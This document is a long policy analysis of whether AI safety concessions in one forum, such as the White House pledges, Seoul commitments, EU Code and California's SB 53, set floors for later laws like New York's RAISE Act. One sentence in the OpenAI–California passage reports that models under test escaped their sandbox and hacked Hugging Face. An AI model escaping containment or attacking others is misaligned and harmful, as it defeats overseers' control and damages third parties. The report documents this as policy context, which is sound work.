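# Whether concessions in one standards forum become the floor for later negotiations on AI safety standards

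## What it means for a concession to become a floor

AI safety standards are binding or voluntary rules about how AI developers test for severe harms, what they publish about their safety work and how quickly they report accidents. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, help write many of these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others negotiate them with governments, legislatures, standards committees and one another. The same terms come up repeatedly, often within months.

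A concession here is a term that a developer accepts in a negotiation and would not have adopted unasked. It becomes a floor when later negotiators treat it as the minimum, so that whatever they agree to is at least as strict. If concessions tend to become floors, a government with little leverage can achieve a lot by going first, and a developer has reason to resist even terms it could easily meet. Otherwise, each government has to negotiate each term itself.

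### Where developers negotiate

A forum is any setting in which people negotiate safety terms. Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work through committees, often staffed by industry experts, and publish voluntary technical standards. Summits bring governments and companies together for a few days and end in declarations or pledges. The White House used a similar format with AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024. In a regulator-led code, a public authority convenes companies and outside experts to draft a text that developers can choose to sign. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Legislatures pass binding law, with developers lobbying from outside.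 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI statutes enacted by California, New York and Illinois. Industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, let developers work out common practice among themselves.

These forums form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one broad issue without a hierarchy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes the UN, the G7, technical standards bodies, AI safety institutes and the summits in the regime complex for AI, and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a survey that coded more than a hundred institutions. A legislature in Sacramento generally has no obligation to adopt what a summit in Seoul agreed, so a term agreed in one forum spreads to another only if some mechanism carries it there. The lack of hierarchy also lets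 dissatisfied parties turn to other forums. The WAICO paper draws on work by Morse and Keohane, who describe how states that dislike the existing rules build rival institutions to contest them. A developer that dislikes a floor can likewise put its effort into a friendlier forum.

### Floor, ceiling, template, no transfer

A developer might agree at a summit to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a year before a state legislature takes up incident reporting. If the legislators refuse to consider anything slower and settle on 72 hours or 24, the summit term has worked as a floor. If the developer persuades them that 72 hours is the most anyone can reasonably ask, and they settle on 72 hours or a week, it has worked as a ceiling. If they borrow the summit's definition of a serious incident but set their own deadline, tighter or looser, the summit text has served as a template. If they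 write the rule from their own materials, there has been no transfer, however similar the two texts look.

One text can be both a template and a floor, because templates concern wording while floors and ceilings concern strictness. If a later text sets exactly the same deadline as the earlier one, the earlier deadline could have been either a floor or a ceiling, and comparing the two documents won't show which. A record of someone trying and failing to get a less strict deadline would suggest a floor, while a failed attempt to get a stricter one would suggest a ceiling.

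People also treat earlier concessions as floors when others do not accept them as such. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Charlie Bullock, an early commenter, gave the company some credit but objected that the draft was weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill from that summer, and said new bills should go further than that one. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint less patiently in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Both men treated the earlier bill as a minimum that Anthropic evidently did not accept.

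### Schelling's intersecting negotiations

The standard account of why a concession in one place might matter in another comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). It starts from bargains in which a range of outcomes would leave both parties better off than no deal. Each side would rather retreat than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so their situation alone does not fix the price, but a commitment can. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth. The seller can see this and must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

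Few negotiators can place such bets, but many can stake their reputation in other negotiations. Schelling considers a union that bargains with many employers and faces a management with one plant and one union. The union can credibly refuse to give way because every other employer would then expect the same concession. Management has no other negotiations to cite, so the union gets better terms. Schelling extends the argument to two parties who will meet again, where each has a reputation to protect with the other. Frontier developers are in both positions because they also negotiate in other forums and keep meeting the same officials.

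The tactic works only if outsiders can see both the opening position and the final result, because otherwise nobody's reputation is at stake. The opposing side can counter it by widening the subject, or by replacing the disputed item with something hard to compare with it, such as fringe benefits instead of a wage rise. Schelling adds that a party about to concede needs a way to reinterpret its earlier position so that the retreat looks consistent, and that a sensible opponent helps it find one. For example, a developer that has sworn off "mandatory audits" may find "periodic independent assessment" easier to sign.

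The argument predicts that a developer will make fewer concessions if it expects them to spread. The argument can also have this effect just by being believed, so a developer benefits from claiming that a term will spread, whether or not it would. Company lobbyists' warnings about dangerous precedents are therefore poor evidence that precedents bind. Similarly, a regulator that supervises a dozen developers can say that if it grants one of them a waiver, it will have to grant the rest one too.

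Later theorists showed that linked negotiations affect one another even without reputations. *Bargaining Power and the Optimal Sequence of Negotiations* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) models one party that bargains in turn with two others of unequal strength. The total gain is largest when the first party bargains with the stronger one first. But if each counterpart benefits from the other's deal, the first party often prefers to start with the weaker one, because it then keeps a larger share of a smaller total. The model applies only loosely to AI standards because it allows cash transfers and a free choice of order, while developers seldom decide when a legislature sits.

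*Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) bears more directly on floors. In its model, two parties bargain over one issue before a second arrives, and each cares more about a different issue. They may put off the first issue, or settle part of it and finish when the second arrives. Delay is more likely when the parties lose little by waiting and the second issue is close. A thin early agreement on AI safety and a stricter text a year later could be two halves of one such bargain, even though they would look just like a floor and a later agreement built on it.

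### Five ways a term can travel

Reputation is the route closest to Schelling. The next counterpart learns that a developer gave way and asks for at least as much. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) is the nearest thing to a direct test. Thirty students bargained over lottery tickets through computer terminals. In each pair one player could win $40 and the other $10, and a player's share of the tickets was his chance of winning. In two of the three groups, the students' first 15 opponents were secretly a computer program. In one group the program pushed the $40 players down to 20–25% of the tickets (at 20%, both players can expect $8), and in the other it steered towards an even split of the tickets. The students then played ten games against one another, and each could see how the opponent had behaved in the last five of the earlier games.

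The $40 players with a record of giving way kept giving way. When they reached a deal, they got 27.3% of the tickets on average, against 43.2% in a control group that never met the program and 49.7% in the even-split group, and the gap did not close over the ten games. So a concession to one party can set the terms with the next. However, the $10 players in that group had also spent 15 games learning that $40 players give way, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a bad reputation from that of a shared belief about the normal split. The groups were also very small, with ten people each.

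That shared belief can itself turn a concession into a floor by making it a focal point, an outcome that negotiators settle on because each expects the other to expect it. Schelling observed that a wage demand is easier to hold at a round number, or on a principle such as cost-of-living increases, than at an odd fraction of a cent. Past deals can also supply focal points. *What Makes a Price Fair?*, a CESifo working paper, reports an experiment in which buyers used to high market prices were more likely to see high prices as fair. Any party can adopt a number from a past deal, not only the party that conceded it, but not everyone does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's SB 53 and the EU Code set deadlines that vary with severity.

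Drafters also copy legal text to save work. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counted the exact five-, eight- and ten-word sequences that guidance documents for American schools share, and gives an example of copied text that appears in a template from the education initiative TeachAI and in the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. These counts don't show who influenced whom, as the study notes. Two states can share a paragraph because both took it from TeachAI, without either reading the other's guidance. Scholars have measured similar copying between trade treaties. Copying spreads wording more reliably than strictness, because a drafter can copy a whole clause and easily change "72 hours" to "15 days".

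A law can adopt another forum's terms by referring to them, without copying them. One way is deemed compliance, a rule that meeting one forum's terms counts as meeting another's. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* (OpenAI, 2025) recommended that California treat developers as compliant once they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The letter argued, in a passage quoted by PYMNTS, that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". Under such a rule, the Code becomes a ceiling for its signatories, because California legislators could write stricter terms and signatories would still owe only the European ones. The Code would instead be a floor if the law required "at least what the Code requires" rather than stating that "compliance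 with the Code suffices".

Finally, rivals match one another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this as a downward pull. Competitors can undercut a laboratory that spends on safety, so when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. Self-interest can also pull standards up. Once a large developer has paid for monitoring staff and review committees, a law that makes everyone pay for them costs it little and its smaller rivals a lot. A critic in Fortune (2026) called this a regulatory "moat" when OpenAI asked for tougher rules in California. On this account, the company that made the concession also spreads it. But rivals don't always match one another. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other big developers over a Massachusetts proposal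 for outside risk assessments every four months.

### Why first-offer experiments settle little

People who follow AI legislation already use the term anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. Mowshowitz called the leaked draft "a template or anchor" in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The large experimental literature on anchoring at first sight supports the idea of a floor.

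*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies. Negotiators who moved first did better by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the size of the first offer correlated with the final agreement at 0.62. According to IMD's *The start of the deal*, the first result means that first movers come out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations. Ambitious first offers also led to more failed talks and more resentment. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports Max Bazerman's caution that some earlier studies dropped failed talks from their results and that study participants may want a deal more than real negotiators do.

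The conditions in these studies are far from those of a standards committee. The effects were smaller when there were more issues to settle, and AI safety texts have dozens. Most of the team's checks found signs of publication bias in the agreement results, and after correction the advantage of simply moving first was no longer statistically reliable. More importantly, 357 of the 374 effects come from one-time interactions, and 366 from vignettes, laboratories or classrooms. The typical study follows one opening number through one conversation between the same two people. These studies hardly address whether a term that one government won in May shapes what another government gets in October, from different people and in a different text.

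### The price of conceding first

The more likely a concession in one forum is to spread to others, the more a developer must gain to justify making it. Suppose there are five forums, and a developer loses 1 unit of value in each one that adopts a term. If the developer concedes the term in one forum, each of the other four adopts it because of that concession with probability p. The expected loss is then 1 + 4p, and conceding is worthwhile only if the developer gains more than that in goodwill, market access or anything else it values. The gain must exceed 1 if the concession never spreads (p = 0), 3 if p = 0.5, and 5 if it always spreads (p = 1). In the last case, the developer should refuse to concede even if it would gain four times what it loses in the first forum.

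In the reverse case, the four later forums would on their own have demanded terms costing the developer 2 each, but they accept the first text at 1 each instead. The developer's cost in those forums falls from 8 to 4. Even if it could have avoided the first forum altogether, conceding there leaves it 3 better off. If each later forum accepts the milder text with probability s and otherwise demands its own terms, the expected saving is 4s, which exceeds the initial cost of 1 when s is above a quarter. A developer in this position should volunteer early and write the text itself. Whether early concession helps or hurts a developer therefore depends on whether later negotiators would otherwise have asked for more or less than the first text requires.

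The definition of p includes only adoptions caused by the concession. Suppose all four later forums adopt the term, but three would have done so anyway. An observer who sees four adoptions out of four concludes that p is 1 and the concession cost 5, when it actually cost 2.

### Telling a floor from a resemblance

A later text may resemble an earlier one without having been influenced by it, so any claim that one caused the other has to pass six checks.

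| Check | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Same party | Did the developer that accepted the earlier term also face the later one? |
| Comparable term | Do both texts impose the same duty, on similar models and events? |
| Order in time | Did negotiators settle the earlier text before anyone drafted the later one? |
| Change in strictness | Is the later term tighter, equal or looser, and did anyone try to go lower? |
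| Documentary trace | Does a letter, a hearing record, a citation or a run of copied text link the two? |
| Rival explanations | Would a shared incident, shared drafters or existing company practice have produced the same result? |

The last check, for other explanations, rules out the most claims of a floor, as OpenAI's dealings with California show. In August 2025 the company wanted the state to accept other forums' terms in place of its own. A year later it was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, which was by then in force. The party, the statute, the order of events and the move towards strictness are all consistent with SB 53 having become OpenAI's floor. But The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* traces the request to July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an event that fell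 outside the law's disclosure rules. A shared incident like this can push every forum in the same direction at once, without any forum taking terms from another. The moat argument also fits the facts, so the floor is at best one of three explanations, and it is the only one that no document supports.

Cases with shared drafters are harder to classify. The same few experts advise legislators, sit on standards committees and help write codes. An expert may reuse a clause because developers have already accepted it, in which case the earlier concession influenced the later text. But she might have written the same clause anyway. The wording would be identical in both cases, so only drafts, correspondence or the expert's own account can show which happened.

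A term that turns an existing company practice into a duty can be a real concession, even if the company's conduct doesn't change on the day it signs, because the company may lose the freedom to stop. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that developers revise their voluntary commitments on their own authority, and that Anthropic changed its safety policy without consulting affected parties or governments, in a revision that outside observers called a significant weakening. On the definition above, however, a developer that already publishes a safety framework concedes nothing by promising to publish one, and a later law that requires publication may simply follow what companies already do.

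## Publishing safety frameworks: from the White House pledges of 2023 to California's law

Between July 2023 and September 2025, negotiators in six forums considered how much a developer must publish about the way it assesses and handles severe risks. The first outcome was a voluntary report on each major new model. The last was a California statute that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which states the severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Publication became harder to avoid over this period, but the promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous was strictest in 2024 and has weakened since.

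### From model reports to company policies

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight voluntary pledges. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers, among other subjects, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), the protection of model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model) and the labelling of AI-generated images and sound. In the sixth pledge, the companies promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering the safety tests they had run, the model's limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. The pledge applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the companies did not have to publish reports on their existing products.

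The companies also didn't promise any standing policy on what to do with red-teaming results. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, pointed out that nothing in the pledges connected red-teaming to the decision to release a model. A company could therefore publish an alarming finding and still release the model.

The companies and the administration both described the pledges as provisional. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration called them a first step towards binding obligations and promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. Outside commentators were less sure that regulation would follow. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledges would help regulation or block it. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*,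 from the law firm Morrison Foerster, said they might guide later rules or might make Congress less inclined to hurry. So even when the pledges were new, people were discussing whether they might act as something like a ceiling on later rules.

Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The September version covered any model stronger than the signatory's own best one. This was stricter for the newcomers, because under the July 2023 wording a company that trailed the leaders might never have had to report on anything.

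Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) lists the same seven companies that made the original White House pledges. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, all of them except Inflection published their policies. The companies signed nothing and faced no penalty for giving little detail.

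The UK government issued a guide alongside the request, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which matters more than the request itself. The first of its nine processes is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. The later frameworks contain almost nothing else. The guide notes that many leading companies had committed to six of the other eight processes in July 2023. It adds two more, on misuse and on training data, because managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had already promised. The guide thus builds on the earlier concessions, as negotiators do with a floor, although it states that it does not mandate any combination of policies.

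The capability-scaling part originated outside Washington. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first such company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September. Anthropic then sent its answers to the British government in a letter of 5 October, three weeks before the guide came out (*Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*). The similar names and the dates suggest that officials drew on METR's and Anthropic's work, and the guide acknowledges that some companies already followed some of its processes.

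Still, the officials did more than copy what companies were already doing. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* compared the six published policies with the 42 practices in the guide and found that no company met more than 82% of them and that several fell well short.

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, at the end of a process named after Hiroshima, the site of that year's summit. The White House had promised this international code in July. Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* describes it as building on the White House pledges, and the wording supports that. Developers are to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", a phrase from the sixth pledge. The code extends that pledge, since developers are to disclose their policies for managing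 risk as well as their findings about particular models, but it sets no thresholds at which they must stop.

Anthropic added that the code could serve as "a baseline for international best practice and domestic regulations". Developers do not often invite legislators to treat a voluntary code as a minimum. But Anthropic's own policy already went further than the code, so the moat argument may explain the invitation.

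### Seoul adds a duty to publish and a promise to stop

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine of them had signed the White House pledges. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Later signatories had brought the total to twenty by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

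The text, which an archive of AI policy documents reprints as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), clearly draws on the White House pledges. In an early paragraph, the signatories affirm a list of "current best practices", which are the eight pledges in their original order. Three phrases, on model weights, AI-generated content and public reporting, each match the pledges word for word for at least fourteen words.

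The White House text was plainly a template for the Seoul text, but it was not a floor on every point, since the Seoul text is looser in places. White House signatories promised red-teaming for societal risks as well as national security threats, while at Seoul they promised it for "severe and novel threats". The Seoul text also omits the references to bias, discrimination and privacy.

The rest of the Seoul text is stricter than anything before it. Each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This filled the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found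 in the White House pledges, and it turned the British guide's preparations for a pause into a commitment.

The undertaking had two weaknesses. Companies set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". They could also change their approach to nearly everything in the text if they announced the change and gave reasons, so a signatory could weaken its promise and still follow the agreed procedure. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

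### Brussels and Sacramento

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a firmer legal basis. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European standards that will spell them out are not due until August 2027 or later. Article 56 of the Act provides for a code to cover the period until then. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from developers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company can decline to sign, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

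Signatories to the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write a framework. According to the passage that METR quotes, its risk tiers must be measurable, defined by what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may go on developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code therefore keeps Seoul's two main ideas, thresholds and a rule on stopping, and a regulator can now check the document. But the Code is weaker than Seoul on publication. Signatories send the full framework to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

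The Act required the drafters to take account of "international approaches", which gave them a legal reason to consult the Seoul text. They also had access to the companies' own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes legislation as now building on those frameworks.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, tracks nine companies. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta declined to sign any of it, and the three Chinese companies have taken no public position.

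Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Neither company singled out the duty to write a framework. xAI accepted the chapter that contains this duty, and Meta had published a framework five months earlier. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that it rejected the commitment it had made in Seoul, though it did reject the EU as the judge of how well it kept that commitment.

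California passed its law after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened a group of experts, whose report the following June favoured transparency. Wiener reworked a second bill, SB 53, to reflect the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

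Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it assesses whether a model has crossed them. The main advance on the voluntary Seoul commitments is the requirement to comply, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law and faces a fine. SB 53 also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which other states have since adapted.

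But the law does not require developers to stop when a model crosses the thresholds they must publish. A developer's framework may allow it to release such a model. The developer can also change the framework at any time, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This procedure is very similar to the one agreed at Seoul.

| Text | Who took it on | What they must publish | Rule on stopping |
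|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | A report on each major new model | None |
| UK request, October 2023 | No one formally; six of seven companies answered in public | An outline of their safety policies | Preparations for a pause, as a suggestion |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Any developer that chooses to follow it | Model reports and risk policies | No set thresholds |
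| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A framework for severe risks | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's thresholds |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Companies that sign | A summary of the framework, where needed | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
| SB 53, September 2025 | All large frontier developers, by law | The framework, with reasons for any change | None |

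SB 1047 would have put a binding rule on stopping into California law, but the governor vetoed it. That failure would fit the view that the Seoul text acted as a ceiling in California rather than a floor. However, the bill's opponents mostly argued about innovation and open models, and the veto doesn't show that anyone in Sacramento regarded Seoul as the most they could ask for.

### How far companies kept their word

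If companies ignore a floor, it is of little use to the next negotiator. The most careful check on the 2023 pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024.

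The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Companies did best where disclosure also helped to sell the product, and all 16 reported their models' capabilities. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven indicators for public reporting, on limitations and appropriate uses. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The abstract gives that average as 17% and the results section gives it as 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores, since eleven companies got zero and none of the other five got more than two-thirds.

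These scores measure disclosure, so a company with good practices scores badly if it publishes little about them. The scores also don't show what the pledges changed, and even a company that scored 83% may have changed nothing in response to its pledge. The researchers suspect that the early signatories did better because their existing practices already fitted the pledges. They recommend that companies state in future what they did differently because of a commitment.

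*How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a smaller project, tested conduct directly. It reviewed how signatories accept reports of flaws, which the fourth pledge covers, and sent them test reports. Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, and Stability AI scored 1. Listing a contact email and answering messages sent to it would have earned 17 points and a place in the top five.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories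 had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found.

The latest evidence, which the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, covers seven of the signatories. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published no framework sixteen months after the deadline, although Mistral had since committed a second time to writing one by signing the EU Code. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their policies into practice. The institute's index lists implementation as still in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

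Some of the published frameworks also omit elements that the companies promised in Seoul, where all of them committed to thresholds and, in the extreme case, a halt. METR compared the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's had neither. On METR's count, only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with capability thresholds and both kinds of halt condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

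### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind, and it contained the clearest version of the promise to stop until Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Seoul promise has no such exception for companies, which agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

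Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any promise a company makes alone. It also applied in May 2024, when Anthropic signed at Seoul despite having plenty of competitors. By 2026, however, the company had come to doubt that its rivals or governments would follow.

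The same rewrite introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of planned safety work, but it also reduced what Anthropic promises to do if its risks grow too large. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions after 3.0, so the document also changes more often than it used to.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some of the four cite their competitors' conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. The institute's reviewers, who want stricter rules, call this a moving goalpost. It could also be an honest statement of what the companies were ever likely to do. Either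 way, the Seoul promise did not hold as a minimum for the companies that had made it.

None of the later texts prevented this. The Seoul procedure allowed changes with published reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons. SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, also requires only an explanation. Only the EU Code still requires a signatory to judge the risks acceptable before proceeding, and Anthropic remains a signatory. The company keeps a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, so it can rewrite its voluntary policy without necessarily changing its commitments to regulators.

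### Did the later texts only record existing practice?

Three companies had already published safety frameworks when the Seoul summit opened: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had released its own only days earlier. They had already done what the summit pledge required, so they conceded nothing by promising to publish a framework.

The other nine frameworks came later, and their timing suggests that the Seoul deadline prompted them. Over half of the twelve were announced in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline gave Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, G42, Cohere and xAI reason to publish by February of that year. Some might have published anyway as their models improved and customers asked questions, but a shared deadline explains the clustering better than nine separate decisions would.

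The Chinese companies weaken the case that signing the Seoul commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks. Zhipu signed but published no framework, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which hadn't signed. The commitments seem to have influenced companies that also faced pressure from Western governments, customers and competitors, but they had no visible effect on companies that didn't. Mistral is an exception because it faced that pressure and still doesn't seem to have been influenced.

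The case that the law grew out of existing practice is stronger for California. The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe published frameworks as a best practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily, though too unevenly. Anthropic, in endorsing the bill, said it would formalise what the company and many of its competitors already did. California also had the idea of a mandatory safety document before the Seoul summit, since SB 1047, as Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol.

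California may have needed the Seoul summit to make SB 53's publication duty easy to pass. By September 2025, most of the companies that the law would cover had a framework to publish, and several had written theirs after signing the Seoul commitments. For those companies, what was existing practice by 2025 had begun as an earlier concession. SB 53 then required them to keep publishing.

Meta and xAI are the best candidates for companies whose Seoul commitments became a floor for later negotiations. Neither had a framework before Seoul, both published one afterwards, and both now have a legal duty to keep doing so. To confirm this, one would want a record of either company asking California for weaker requirements and legislators refusing because it had already agreed to more. The public texts and compliance studies contain no such exchange. They support the narrower claim that the Seoul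 commitments helped create the practice California made compulsory, and that California's law omitted the Seoul commitment that would have obliged a developer to stop.

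## California's terms in New York, Illinois and Congress

SB 53 has no rule on stopping, but other legislators have borrowed heavily from the rest of it. In the fourteen months after Governor Newsom signed it, New York rewrote a stricter bill to resemble it, and Illinois passed a similar law that adds an outside audit. A Utah legislator proposed a similar bill, which failed. Two members of Congress then put much of SB 53's wording into a federal bill that would override it. Because nearly all of these bills and laws cover the same few companies, comparing them is a good way to see whether one legislature's terms bind the next.

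### New York gives up its ban and keeps its deadline

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They would have had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done in California.

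Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after California had enacted SB 53. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend them. Hochul reportedly first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with SB 53's. She and the sponsors agreed on a law based mostly on SB 53 that kept some of New York's own terms, and the legislature passed the amendments in early 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

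| Term | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Main deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
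| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| State body that receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

New York thus dropped its ban and cut its maximum fines by 90 percent. It kept a deadline one-fifth as long as California's and added an office with which large developers must register.

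SB 53 was clearly the template for the amended law, which Hochul's announcement described as building on California's framework. On the ban, SB 53 may also have been a ceiling, because New York's legislators had voted for a stricter term and Hochul reduced it to California's level. But she had other reasons to drop the ban, and might have done so even without SB 53. Newsom had vetoed a similar ban in 2024, before SB 53 existed. On 11 December 2025, days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

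The deadline is better evidence. If the reports of Hochul's first proposal are right, an attempt to move New York from 72 hours to California's 15 days failed, so California's term did not act as a ceiling. The minimum that held was the 72 hours in the bill New York's legislators had already passed.

### An audit in Illinois, a refusal in Utah

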